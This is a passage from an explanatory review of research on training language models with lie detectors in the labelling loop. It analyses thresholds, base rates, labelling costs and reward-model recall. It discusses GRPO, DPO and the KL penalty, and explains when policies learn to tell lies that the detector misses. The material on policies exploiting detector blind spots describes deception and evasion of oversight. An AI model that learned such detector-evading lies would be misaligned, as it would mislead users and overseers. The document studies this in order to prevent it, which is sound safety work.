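Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, which they did not test. Responses that are clearly honest probably score low on the detector and pass, while ambiguous ones are more likely to be flagged. Automatically rejecting flagged responses would then give clearly honest responses a higher average reward than ambiguous ones. A policy that learned this preference would become more clearly honest, which would be an acceptable outcome.

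The pair table suggests that wrong flags mostly weaken the training preference for truth over lies, without reversing it. At high sensitivity, when the detector wrongly flags the truth in a pair, it nearly always flags the lie too. The pair is then a tie, so its label is random. The harmful case, in which the detector flags the truth and misses the lie, makes up only 0.5% of pairs at t = 99% and q = 50%.

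False flags weaken a reward model's preference for truth when flags lead to automatic rejection. Suppose the model can tell truths from lies but cannot predict which truths the detector will flag. It would score truths higher than lies by a margin that matches how often truths win. When the detector catches 99% of lies (t = 99%), that margin is 1.94 points under expert review. Under automatic rejection, it falls to 1.63 points if the detector flags 10% of truths (q = 10%) and to 0.78 points if it flags 50%. At this sensitivity, the reward model would still prefer truths until the detector flagged about 99% of them.

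Treating a flag as a verdict makes lies win as often as they would if about 5% of the labels in the expert-review data were swapped at random when q = 10%, or 25% when q = 50%. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured how random swaps affect reward models, using a public dataset of human preferences and two small models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The smaller model still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly with 30% of the labels swapped, and it fell to chance only at 50%. The score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank much sooner, halving at 16% of labels swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

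A smaller lead may have little effect on the policy in these experiments. In both papers, the policy generates eight responses to each prompt, and the training algorithm normalises their rewards within the group. The standard version subtracts the group's average and divides by the spread. If all the gaps between scores shrink by the same factor, dividing by the spread restores them. Hollinsworth and colleagues also adjust the drift penalty during training so that every policy moves about equally far from its starting point. A weak preference for honesty can then move the policy almost as far as a strong one, provided that nothing else in the scores outweighs it.

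That condition could fail. In Wu's experiments, the correlation between a response's score and its length rose as the labels got worse, from 0.16 on clean labels to 0.39 on completely random ones. When Wu had the corrupted reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses, their choices got steadily worse as corruption increased. Noise can therefore do harm, though DolusChat may be less vulnerable to it because its truths and lies are easy to tell apart. One of Cundy and Gleave's reward models recognised truthful responses almost perfectly at every sensitivity they tried.

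Wrong flags also affect the training data for the stage before reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns to imitate the chosen responses. At t = 99% and q = 50%, about 18,400 of the 58,500 chosen responses would be lies, compared with 7,300 under expert review. However, in Cundy and Gleave's expert-review runs, this stage barely changed how often the model lied, even at low sensitivities, where lies won a similarly large share of the comparisons. They suggest that one pass over such noisy data was not enough for the model to learn the pattern.

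### Where the pair arithmetic stops working

The calculation assumes that the reward model cannot predict the flags, and the 2025 argument assumes that it can. If it can, it would score a flagged truth as low as a caught lie and a passed truth well above both. A policy could then raise its score by writing truths that sound plainly true, as Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest. Lies that evade the detector could raise its score further, but the reward model can learn to score them highly only from examples of missed lies, which appear in 1% of pairs at t = 99%. Whether or not the reward model learns to predict the flags, a wrong flag never makes a lie score higher than a truth that passes.

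The exception would be a prompt for which every truthful answer sets off the detector. A truthful answer would then score −1 however the policy phrased it, so the policy would lose nothing by lying. A detector with this systematic error could do real harm on some topics even if its overall false-positive rate were low. Neither paper reports results by topic, so neither could have found such an error.

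Each wrong flag may do more damage when a detector flags fewer truths, and Wu's results give some support for this. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to separate changed the smaller model's preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% for swapping the easiest 30% and 44% for training on random labels. Truths that sound like lies are probably hard cases too. An in-domain detector that flags 10% of truths may concentrate its errors on them, whereas one that flags half of all truths must also be flagging many ordinary ones.

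An experiment could separate the explanations by rejecting the same number of truths at random instead of the ones the detector flags. If the policy stayed equally honest, random rejection would be enough to explain the result. If it became less honest, the detector's choice of which truths to reject must have been helping.

The average rate at which lies win is a poor guide to how a policy behaves. Lies win 31.5% of pairs both with expert review at t = 68% and with automatic rejection at t = 99% and q = 50%. Yet when Hollinsworth and colleagues trained an 8B policy under expert review at t = 70%, their automated judge classed 74% of its responses as deceptive. At t = 99%, automatic rejection left undetected deception about as low as expert review did. With expert review at t = 68%, about a third of the pairs contain a missed lie, and lying usually wins those pairs. With automatic rejection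 at t = 99%, most of the lies' wins come from coin flips, which give the policy no consistent way of lying to imitate.

### Noise at low sensitivity

Hollinsworth and colleagues found that automatic rejection gave highly variable results at lower sensitivities. Wrong flags are unlikely to be the cause, because at t = 68% and q = 0.1%, a dataset of 60,000 truths has only 60 of them, and the two schemes otherwise assign labels with the same probabilities. The differences between the schemes at lower sensitivities probably come from variation between training runs, which can produce different results even on nearly identical data.

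This is also a reason to be careful with the single policy behind the 2025 rise. In the follow-up, results varied less at high sensitivity, so an outlier at t = 95% is harder to dismiss than one at 65% would be. But Cundy and Gleave had already described their results under automatic rejection as noisier than those under expert review, and they did not report repeated runs at 95% that could show whether the outlier was due to chance.

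## What changes when deception is rare?

Every pair in DolusChat contains one lie, so all the results so far are for a base rate of one half. A developer who labels a model's own answers will usually find a smaller share of lies, which depends on the prompts. Cundy and Gleave report that before they trained their model, it lied in about 22% of its answers to DolusChat prompts, which are written to give a model something to hide.

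Ordinary use produces far less deception. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI ran automated graders over ChatGPT conversations. For every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, the graders counted 322 that fabricated facts, 259 that misrepresented what work the model had completed, 247 that concealed uncertainty and 207 that lied about tools. The total is about 1%, or slightly less if some answers fall into two categories. Newer models may deceive less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card forecasts that the model will conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent its work about 30% less often.

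The 1% figure also comes from a detector. A grader that wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers would flag about 300 per 100,000 even if no answers were fabricated. OpenAI acknowledges that its judge for fabricated facts has lower precision, so more of its flags are wrong. The true rate could therefore be well under 1%. The calculations below use 10% for data from prompts that tempt a model to lie and 1% for ordinary traffic.

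### The same detector with fewer lies

The rates t and q stay the same when the base rate of lies, f, changes, as long as the lies and truths are of the same kind. The disagreement share D changes because it weights the two error rates by f and 1 − f. D is lowest where the slope of the ROC curve equals (1−f)/f, which is 1 at a base rate of 50%, 9 at 10% and 99 at 1%. At f = 1%, lowering the threshold reduces D only while t rises at least 99 times as fast as q.

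In the bell-curve model of Cundy and Gleave's detector, where the peaks for truths and lies are d = 3.48 standard deviations apart, the best threshold lies

ln((1−f)/f) / d

standard deviations above the halfway point. That is 0.63 at f = 10% and 1.32 at f = 1%. The table applies the model to 120,000 responses and compares the best threshold for each base rate with the best one for balanced data.

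| Base rate f | Threshold | t | q | Missed lies | Wrong flags | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | best for 50% | 96% | 4.1% | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4.1% |
| 10% | best for 50% | 96% | 4.1% | 490 | 4,400 | 4.1% |
| 10% | best for 10% | 87% | 0.9% | 1,600 | 960 | 2.1% |
| 1% | best for 50% | 96% | 4.1% | 50 | 4,900 | 4.1% |
| 1% | best for 1% | 66% | 0.1% | 410 | 130 | 0.4% |

At the threshold that suits balanced data, the detector mislabels about 4% of lies and 4% of truths, so D is about 4% whatever the mix. But at f = 1% there are 99 truths for every lie, so about 99% of the mislabeled examples are truths flagged as lies. A detector that flagged nothing would have a D of 1%, so by this measure, using the balanced threshold when lies are this rare is about four times as bad as having no detector.

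The thresholds that Cundy and Gleave report show the same shift without the model. At f = 10%, D is 3.3% at t = 68%, 1.8% at t = 91% and 9.1% at t = 99%. At f = 1%, it is 0.4%, 1.1% and 9.9%, so the best of the three moves from t = 91% to the strictest, t = 68%. The 66% in the table is still rough, because it depends on the strict end of the curve, where the evidence is poorest.

Minimising D at f = 1% also means missing a third of the lies. In the balanced experiments, policies trained with a sensitivity of around 70% mostly lied. But the 410 missed lies are only 0.3% of the data, and a detector would need a sensitivity above 99% to make them that rare in a balanced dataset. High sensitivity and few missed lies always went together in those experiments, so we can't tell from the results which one a developer would need when deception is rare.

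### When most flags are wrong

With f = 1% and t = 96%, the detector flags about 6,000 of the 120,000 responses, and about 1,150 of those are lies. Roughly four flags in five are wrong, even though the detector classifies 96% of all responses correctly. People who hear "96% accurate" tend to assume that a flagged response is probably a lie, which is the base-rate fallacy.

Other fields faced this problem long before anyone built lie detectors for language models. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits Stefan Axelsson with pointing out in 2000 that a useful system for detecting network intrusions needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) lists accuracy, threshold and base rate as the three things that determine how often a test makes each kind of error. An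 appendix to the report considers screening staff among whom at most one in 1,000 is a serious security risk. Even on optimistic assumptions about the polygraph, at least hundreds of truthful people would fail the test for each spy or terrorist it caught.

When deception is rare, Cundy and Gleave's detector would do much better than a test with an AUC of 0.9. If one person in 1,000 is lying, a test with an AUC of 0.9 that catches 80% of liars flags about 200 truthful people for each liar it catches, according to the bell-curve model. With an AUC of 0.993 and the same catch rate, it flags about 5.

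Detectors that try to spot when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent are a more recent example. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector had an AUC of 0.879 but raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were attacks. The detectors also flagged harder harmless runs more often than plainly benign ones, so their false-positive rates depended on which harmless runs were in the test. Truthful answers in ordinary traffic may likewise be easier or harder for a lie detector than those in DolusChat, so q may differ too. At a base rate of 1%, each extra percentage point in q adds almost 1,200 wrong flags to the 120,000 responses, about as many as there are lies.

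Small errors in setting the threshold therefore have large effects, and they are easy to make. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate a deception probe from 2025 whose threshold was meant to flag 1% of honest responses. The published code had calculated the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting this lowered the probe's sensitivity on one dataset from 96% to 73.2%. Rare deception does make the threshold easier to set in one way, because a developer who labels randomly chosen responses to find lies will also collect thousands of honest ones, many more than the 325 that Cundy and Gleave used to set their threshold.

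### What the wrong flags do

At f = 1%, automatic rejection with the balanced threshold would give the lowest reward to about 4,900 truthful responses and the highest to only 50 lies. Wrongly flagging truthful responses did little harm in the experiments, but every truthful response there competed with a lie, which the detector had usually flagged too.

Suppose instead that the developer pairs responses at random. At f = 1%, 98% of pairs contain two truths and only 2% contain a lie. If the detector's errors are independent, it flags exactly one of two truths in about 8% of all pairs, which is about four times the number of pairs that contain a lie. Under the reward rule, the flagged truth loses 88% of those comparisons. If the wrongly flagged truths share a tone or topic, the reward model would get thousands of examples that penalise that tone or topic.

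This could make a policy avoid certain honest answers, though it would not directly reward lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested only truth-versus-lie pairs, so their reassuring result may not hold for randomly paired data with few lies.

Under expert review, wrong flags cost money instead. The total number of reviews at the balanced threshold falls as lies become rarer, from about 60,000 at f = 50% to 16,000 at 10% and 6,000 at 1%. But the number of reviews per caught lie rises from about one to more than five. A poorly matched detector raises that number much further. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used detectors trained on MASK with Qwen models, q was above 30% at t = 90%. At f = 1%, an expert would have to read at least 33 truthful responses for every lie caught.

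### How many expert labels the scheme needs

Reviewing flags is only part of the cost, because experts also have to find the lies on which the developer trains the detector. In an appendix, Cundy and Gleave give a formula for the total number of expert labels:

m = n_train/f + n_total·(t·f + q·(1−f)).

Here n_train is the number of lies needed to train the detector and n_total is the number of responses in the main dataset. The first term is the number of responses an expert has to label to find the training lies by searching at random. If one response in ten is a lie, the expert has to label about ten responses for each lie found. The second term is the number of flagged responses, which includes both caught lies and honest responses flagged by mistake.

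Cundy and Gleave work through three cases with 120,000 responses, all with t = 80%. Two use a detector trained on 3,000 lies, with q = 1%, and the other uses a detector trained on only 300, with q = 5%.

| Base rate | Lies used for training | Labels to train the detector | Caught lies | Wrong flags | Total expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 48,000 | 600 | 54,600 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 9,600 | 1,080 | 40,680 |
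| 10% | 300 | 3,000 | 9,600 | 5,400 | 18,000 |

At f = 10%, almost three quarters of the labels the better detector uses go to training it. The worse detector makes five times as many wrong flags but needs 27,000 fewer training labels, so Cundy and Gleave suggest that a developer might deliberately choose a worse detector when lies are rare. The choice depends on the size of the dataset, because the detector is trained only once, while wrong flags use labels in every batch. At these error rates, the better detector needs fewer labels overall above about 750,000 responses.

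Cundy and Gleave do not work out the case of f = 1%. Finding 3,000 lies would then take about 300,000 labels, more than if experts labeled the whole dataset. Training a detector on 300 lies would still be practical. If it kept the same error rates, the total would be 36,900 labels, including 30,000 to find the 300 lies.

A cheap detector is harder to justify under automatic rejection, because its wrong flags stay in the data as wrong labels. At f = 10%, D would be 6.5% with the cheaper detector and 2.9% with the better one.

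### Would random checks do as well?

A developer could skip the detector and have experts check the same number of responses at random. To compare the two strategies, Cundy and Gleave calculate the average reward that a lie receives. A lie earns −1 if an expert sees it and 2 if not, so when experts see a share s of the lies, the average is

2 − 3s.

With a detector, s is the sensitivity, so at t = 80% a lie earns −0.4 on average, whatever the base rate. With random checks, s is m/n_total, the share of all responses that the experts can check. A truth earns 1 either way, so random checks discourage lying only if a lie earns less than 1 on average.

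The averages that Cundy and Gleave report for random checks do not follow from their formula. The next table gives both the reported averages and those calculated from the formula.

| Case | Share of responses checked | Average reward for a lie, recalculated | As printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 50%, trained on 3,000 lies | 45.5% | 0.64 | −0.29 |
| f = 10%, trained on 3,000 lies | 33.9% | 0.98 | 0.24 |
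| f = 10%, trained on 300 lies | 15.0% | 1.55 | 1.475 |

The printed 1.475 comes from dividing the 3,000 training labels by 60,000 responses instead of 120,000. The same error would give 0.23 for the middle case, close to the printed 0.24, but it does not explain the −0.29.

Cundy and Gleave's conclusions still hold after the correction, including their main point that a detector is worth having when lies are rare and the detector takes few resources to train. Only the last figure is above 1, so random checks would encourage lying in that case and discourage it in the other two, while the detector would discourage it in all three.

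But the middle case is much closer than the printed figure suggests. The average reward for lying falls below 1 once experts check a third of all responses, or 40,000, and the budget in that case is 40,680 checks. The answer also depends on how one measures the incentive. If it is measured by comparisons won, lying has an advantage until experts see about 38% of the lies, the same break-even point as for a detector's sensitivity. At 33.9%, lies would still win 52% of comparisons with truths, so by this measure random checks would slightly encourage lying.

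With f = 1% and the cheap detector's budget of 36,900 labels, random checks would cover 31% of responses, and a lie would earn about 1.08 on average. Random checks come this close to discouraging lies only because finding the detector's training examples takes so many labels. Once the detector exists, experts need just 6,900 more labels to review 80% of the lies in a new batch of 120,000 responses. The same number of random checks would reach about 6% of the lies.

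A policy cannot learn to write lies that escape random checks, because the text does not affect which responses an expert reads. The averages leave out this advantage. Cundy and Gleave state that their comparison assumes the policy does not learn to fool the detector, but their main experiments test whether it does.

### Finding lies more cheaply

When lies are rare, random search accounts for most of the labelling cost, so a developer has good reason to look for lies in other ways. Cundy and Gleave mention training the detector in stages, with an early version choosing which responses the experts label next. If the cheap detector were that early version, about one in seven of its flags would be a lie at f = 1%, so finding each new example would take about 7 labels instead of 100. But these would all be lies that the early detector already recognises, and the later one might never be trained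 on the kinds the early one misses.

Another option is to ask the model to lie. To collect deceptive answers from Llama models, Hollinsworth and colleagues added instructions such as "Please be deceptive in your response" to many of the prompts and had an automated judge verify the results. With up to ten retries, they obtained a truthful and a deceptive answer for about 90% of DolusChat prompts. But lies told on request may differ from those a model tells unprompted, and Cundy and Gleave warn that a shortage of natural examples could force developers to rely on a detector trained on a different kind of text.

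Such a mismatch can produce many wrong flags. In the follow-up, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on answers written by the commercial models and applied it to an 8B Llama model's own answers. At high sensitivities, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones. If 1% of responses were lies (f = 1%), the detector would wrongly flag over 59,000 of 120,000 responses while catching fewer than 1,200 lies.

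## What do reward models and policies learn when missed lies are rare?

Even when a detector catches 99% of lies, a policy that told only lies the detector misses would score higher than an honest one. Training will push the policy toward those lies only if the reward model first learns to score these few above the truth while scoring most lies far below it.

### What the reward model recognises

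Cundy and Gleave measured how well a reward model learns this exception. The scores of their standard reward model are hard to compare with the true rewards because the scores have no fixed zero point. The researchers therefore also trained a categorical reward model on the true reward of each response, which is 2 for a missed lie, 1 for a truth, −1 for a caught lie and −5 for junk such as random tokens. This model estimates the probability that a response belongs to each of the four classes, and its score is the average of the four rewards, weighted by those probabilities.

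Recall here means the share of responses in a class that the reward model scores within 0.5 of their true reward. Recall for truths was close to 100% at every sensitivity, so the model distinguished truths from lies well. Recall for missed lies fell steadily as the detector became more sensitive, from about 70% at t = 60% to almost zero near t = 100%. Recall for caught lies rose from about 80% to almost 100% over the same range.

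Cundy and Gleave give two reasons for the fall. First, when most lies are caught, a reward model that is unsure about a lie does best to score it as caught. Second, when few lies are missed, the model has few examples from which to learn how missed lies differ from caught ones.

The first reason is that when missed lies are rare, the reward model needs very strong evidence before "missed" becomes the better guess. At t = 99%, there are 99 caught lies for every missed one, so the evidence has to outweigh odds of 99 to 1. Suppose the reward model can use a feature of the text that is 50 times as common in missed lies as in caught ones. That would normally be strong evidence, but a lie with this feature is still about twice as likely to be a caught one.

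To score a lie above the truth, the categorical model needs even more evidence. If it is sure that a response is a lie and gives it a probability p of being a missed one, the score is

2p − (1−p) = 3p − 1,

which is greater than 1 only if p is above two thirds. At t = 99%, that takes a feature 198 times as common in missed lies as in caught ones. The next table gives the same figure for the other sensitivities at which Cundy and Gleave report recall.

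| Sensitivity t | Caught lies per missed lie | Evidence needed to score a lie above the truth | Recall of missed lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 3 to 1 | about 70% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 4.7 to 1 | about 55% |
| 88% | 7.3 | 15 to 1 | about 35% |
| 99% | 99 | 198 to 1 | near zero |

The standard reward model's task is harder because its labels show only which response won. At t = 99%, the detector missed about one in 17 of the winning lies. It caught the other 16, which won by chance.

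However, the odds matter only while the reward model is uncertain. The detector always gives the same response the same score, which it computes from the activations of the model that the reward model starts from. A reward model that had learned to reproduce this score could pick out the missed lies, however rare. Low recall therefore shows that the reward model has not finished learning, and more data or a better learner could raise it.

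Higher sensitivity may also change which kinds of lies are missed. Lowering the threshold first catches the missed lies with the highest detector scores, so those still missed at t = 99% are the ones the detector scores as most truthful. They may be harder to recognise for this reason as well as because they are rare.

Reward models have similar trouble with rare patterns in other settings. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) compares balanced preference data with data in which one group supplies ten times as many examples as the others. That is roughly the ratio of caught to missed lies at t = 91%. The imbalance biased the reward that a standard method learned, and policies trained on that reward did worse on tasks that depended on the minority's preferences.

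### Learning from its own answers or from someone else's

A policy can learn from preference labels on-policy or off-policy, and Cundy and Gleave tried both. On-policy training is the reinforcement learning described earlier, in which the policy learns from its own responses. For this they used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares eight responses to each prompt. Each run produced 150,000 responses, or about 18,750 groups of eight.

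In off-policy training, the policy learns from responses that something else wrote. Cundy and Gleave used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. For a prompt x with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, it minimises

−log σ( β·log[π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − β·log[π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)] ).

Here π is the probability that the policy assigns to a response, π_ref is the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to it, β is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the policy, relative to the reference, raises the probability of the chosen response by more than that of the rejected one. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO does not depend on how the responses were produced, so they can come from another model,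 as they do in DolusChat.

With GRPO, policies were mostly honest at high sensitivity, but deception rose sharply to over 85% once sensitivity fell below about 75%. With DPO, deception rose gradually as sensitivity fell and stayed under 25% at realistic sensitivities. Cundy and Gleave looked more closely at three policies, using 100 prompts for each. A GRPO policy trained at t = 95% lied in 8% of its responses, and one trained at t = 57% lied in 93%. A DPO policy trained at t = 82% lied in 15%.

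The 93% is surprising given the average reward for a lie, which is 2 − 3t. On average, lying does better than honesty only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. At t = 57%, the average lie gets a reward of 0.29 and wins only about 38% of its comparisons, and at t = 70% its reward is −0.1. A policy that could not tell one kind of lie from another should have been honest at both sensitivities, yet GRPO policies trained in this range lied in most of their responses.

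The reward model must therefore have learned at least part of the exception, and the policy must have found lies that benefited from it. The detector scores support this, since nearly all the responses from the policy trained at t = 57% scored below the labelling threshold. The DPO policy's responses had clearly elevated scores, which suggests it had not adapted to the detector in the same way.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to the feedback each method provides. A GRPO policy generates eight responses to the same prompt and gets a score for each, so it can learn which kinds of lie score well. DPO uses one pair of responses per prompt, and the two differ in many ways besides the one that affects the detector's score.

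The algorithms may account for only part of the gap between GRPO and DPO, although the paper argues that they must be the cause because both methods had the same prompts and labels. The training recipes also differed. The reward model behind GRPO made four passes over the data, while DPO made two and used label smoothing. Both differences would make it harder for DPO to learn a rare pattern.

The training that makes DPO policies honest may also make their responses worse. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) points out that DPO learns from true labels, but only on a fixed set of responses that can be far from what the policy itself would write. In an experiment on a public preference dataset, a DPO policy kept getting better at predicting which response people preferred, while its own responses improved at first and then got worse compared with the reference model's. DolusChat does not measure how good an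 honest answer is, so Cundy and Gleave's experiments could not have revealed such a decline.

### The KL penalty

In on-policy training, the penalty for drifting away from a reference model is part of what the policy maximises:

reward − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference. It is zero if the two are identical. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, adds that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the reference is the model after it has learned to imitate the chosen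 responses.

The constant β controls how strong the penalty is, and its effect can be surprisingly large. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy under such a penalty is

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward for response y and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one response scores higher than another by a gap Δ, the penalised optimum therefore multiplies the reference model's odds between them by exp(Δ/β).

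At Cundy and Gleave's default of β = 0.1, a one-point reward gap multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by e^10, or about 22,000. Suppose the reference model writes a kind of lie once for every 1,000 truths, and the reward model scores it one point above the truth. The best policy would then write that lie about 96% of the time. At β = 0.5, the same gap multiplies the odds by only 7.4, and the lie would stay below 1%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly shows that, for binary rewards, any reward advantage outweighs closeness to the original model when β is small enough.

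These are optimal policies, and real training may stop well short of them. But Cundy and Gleave's results at t ≈ 68% follow the same pattern. With β below 0.05, about 90% of responses were undetected lies, and deception fell steeply as β increased. They conclude that the penalty, which most developers think of as a way to keep text fluent, helped keep the policy honest.

At t ≈ 91%, weakening the penalty made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave take this to mean that the reward model had not learned from the few missed lies. This is probably their best evidence that rarity limits learning, because a weak penalty should amplify any preference the reward model has for missed lies. If the policy still doesn't lie much, either the reward model lacks that preference or the policy never finds the lies it would reward.

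For DPO, β made no significant difference. At t ≈ 90%, deception stayed below 10% even with very low values.

### Why deception rises so abruptly

Cundy and Gleave warn that the reward model's recall may not fully explain how the policies behave. As t falls from 88% to 70%, recall of missed lies rises from about 35% to 55%, while deception by policies trained with the categorical reward model rises from about 25% to 90%. Cundy and Gleave think such a modest gain in recall is unlikely to make a policy lie almost four times as often.

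Part of the answer may be that recall doesn't account for how common missed lies are. At t = 88%, 12% of lies are missed and the reward model recognises 35% of those, so about 4% of all lies get close to the top reward. At t = 70%, 30% are missed and the reward model recognises 55% of those, so the share is about 17%. If the policy's early lies resemble those in the dataset, each is about four times as likely to earn a high score at the lower sensitivity. The match with the fourfold rise in deception is partly luck, because the two need not be proportional, but the incentive clearly changes more than recall alone suggests.

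GRPO can also turn a small difference in reward into a strong training signal. Suppose a group contains seven truthful responses that each score exactly 1 and one lie that scores 1.1. After the algorithm subtracts the group's average and divides by the spread, the lie's score is √7, or about 2.65. It would be the same if the lie had originally scored 2, and −2.65 if it had scored 0.9, because only the sign of the difference matters in such a group. In practice, truthful responses vary in score, which weakens the effect, but a slight shift in the reward model can still reverse the direction in which a policy moves.

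If a policy starts out lying in a fifth of its responses, about one group in 15 contains a highly rewarded lie at t = 88%, compared with about one in four at t = 70%. Each time the policy is rewarded for such a lie, it becomes more likely to write another, so later groups can contain more of them. These figures are calculated from the reported recall. Cundy and Gleave did not track how often such lies appeared during training.

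The size of the jump also depends on the training recipe. Hollinsworth and colleagues found a shallower curve in their follow-up. At t = 70%, their 8B policy lied in 57.5% of its responses when they used the 2025 judging instructions, compared with well over 80% in the original experiments. With their own instructions, which catch more lies of omission, the figure was 74%. They think the most likely causes are how they controlled the KL penalty and the shorter training of the reward model.

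A stronger KL penalty could well make a difference. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' 8B runs at t ≈ 70%, the penalty coefficient averaged 0.18, at which a one-point reward lead multiplies the odds by about 260 instead of 22,000. But when they repeated their main Llama runs with a fixed coefficient, the rates of undetected deception were very similar, even though the policies drifted by quite different amounts. This counts somewhat against the KL explanation.

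### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave also trained policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the results varied too much to show a trend. All three sizes had low rates of deception above t = 90%. Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the comparison to five Llama models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and six Qwen models, from 600 million to 32 billion.

The effect of model size was hard to predict. Hollinsworth and colleagues explain in their summary that larger models make better lie detectors, but also reward models that can better represent a labeller's blind spots and policies that can better exploit them.

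To see what the reward models had learned, the researchers calculated the probability that a reward model scores a randomly chosen undetected lie above a randomly chosen honest response. A value of 0.5 means no preference, and a value near 1 means that undetected lies almost always score higher. Runs with a stronger preference for undetected lies tended to produce more undetected deception, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.87 for Llama and 0.73 to 0.94 for Qwen.

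The reward models' preference for missed lies weakened as the detector became more sensitive. At sensitivities up to 80%, this preference grew significantly stronger with model size, so larger reward models were better at learning that missed lies are rewarded. At higher sensitivities, there was no significant trend with size.

The results at high sensitivity are harder to interpret than they look because of how the test defines an undetected lie. To make runs comparable, Hollinsworth and colleagues always count a lie as undetected if it scores below 0.999, whatever threshold they used for labelling. With Cundy and Gleave's detector, about a fifth of lies score below 0.999. A detector set to t = 99% would catch about 19 out of 20 of those, and even a perfect reward model would score the caught lies below the truth.

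On this test, a perfect reward model trained at t = 99% would therefore score only about 0.05, and one that had learned nothing about the exception would score 0, so the measure can hardly distinguish between them. Some of the decline at high sensitivity would occur even if the reward model learned the exception perfectly, and the lack of a trend with model size does not show that large reward models fail to learn it. The problem doesn't arise up to t = 80%, because the labelling detector would miss practically all the lies in the test.

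Larger policies were less deceptive. At t = 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend was statistically significant for Llama at all five sensitivities. It held without the 405B model at sensitivities of 80% and above, but depended on a single run of that model at the lowest sensitivities. The Qwen models showed a clear decline at t = 90% and t = 99%, but no significant decline at 70% or below.

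To explain this trend, Hollinsworth and colleagues point to the models' own tendency to deceive. Before this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers to around 80% of the prompts, and the largest to fewer than 20%. Better detectors are not an obvious explanation, because at a fixed sensitivity a better detector makes fewer wrong flags, and under expert review the expert corrects those anyway. Larger reward models should have made matters worse, at least up to t = 80%.

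Some of this deception may be plain error. The judge counts a response as deceptive if it tries to make the reader believe something the context does not support, and Hollinsworth and colleagues note that small models tend to make up content. The 34% for the 1B model may therefore include many responses in which the model failed to follow its instructions, and a drop in such mistakes would have little to do with lie detectors.

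### How much depends on the reference model

The KL penalty keeps a policy close to its reference model, so a deceptive reference model should lead to a more deceptive policy. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared this influence with the reward model's using a regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes with each factor while holding the others constant. The outcome was the final policy's rate of undetected deception. The factors, put on a common scale, were the reward model's preference for undetected lies and the reference model's rate of undetected deception.

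They repeated the analysis for 14 groups of experiments. The reward model and the reference model both had positive coefficients in every group, and in 12 groups the two coefficients did not differ significantly. In the other two, the reward model mattered more, and the effect of the reference model was indistinguishable from zero. So the reference model seems to matter about as much as the reward model, though some groups were so small (one had nine runs) that the test could easily have missed a real difference.

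The analysis is also observational. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not vary the reference model's honesty while keeping everything else the same, and they acknowledge that a variable such as model size could affect both factors and the outcome. They say the results suggest comparable causal effects.

A simple calculation shows why the reference model could matter so much. In the main runs, training adjusted the penalty to keep the KL divergence near 0.15. If that figure applies to whole responses rather than single tokens, it limits how far the rate of lying can move. A policy could reach a lying rate of at most about 37% from a reference that lies 15% of the time, and about 74% from one that lies 47% of the time.

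These last two numbers are also the rates that Hollinsworth and colleagues report for the 8B reference model and policy at t = 70%. The close match is probably a coincidence, since otherwise it would mean that nothing else changed in how the policy writes. But the calculation shows that a limit on drift protects honesty only if the reference model is honest to begin with.

Training on preference data can undermine that condition, because the reference model learns to imitate the chosen responses, some of which are lies. Under the 2025 judging instructions, the follow-up's original 8B model lied in 23.5% of its responses, and the reference model at t = 70% lied in 39%. Cundy and Gleave found almost no increase at this stage. They caution that their starting models had already been trained to be honest, and that the results might differ for a model without such training.

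### Can a developer rely on rarity?

The policy still has an incentive to lie when missed lies are rare. But a more sensitive detector can keep the policy honest if the reward model fails to learn the exception for missed lies and instead follows the general pattern, which is that truths beat lies once the detector catches more than about 38% of lies.

The experiments mostly fit this account. Recall of missed lies falls as they become rarer, and at t ≈ 91% the policy stays fairly honest even under a weak KL penalty. GRPO policies trained at 57% to 70% lied although the average lie lost, so the exception can clearly be learned when there are enough examples of it. (Whether "enough" means a large number or a large share is a separate question.)

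If policies are honest because the reward model fails to learn from rare missed lies, a better reward model should need a more sensitive detector to keep them honest. Cundy and Gleave tested this with the categorical reward model, which they use as a stand-in for a more powerful one. It learns from the true reward of each response, so it can learn more from the same number of examples. Policies trained with it became honest only above t ≈ 75%, compared with about 60% for the standard reward model. Cundy and Gleave add that with unlimited data, both reward models would reach the same solution.

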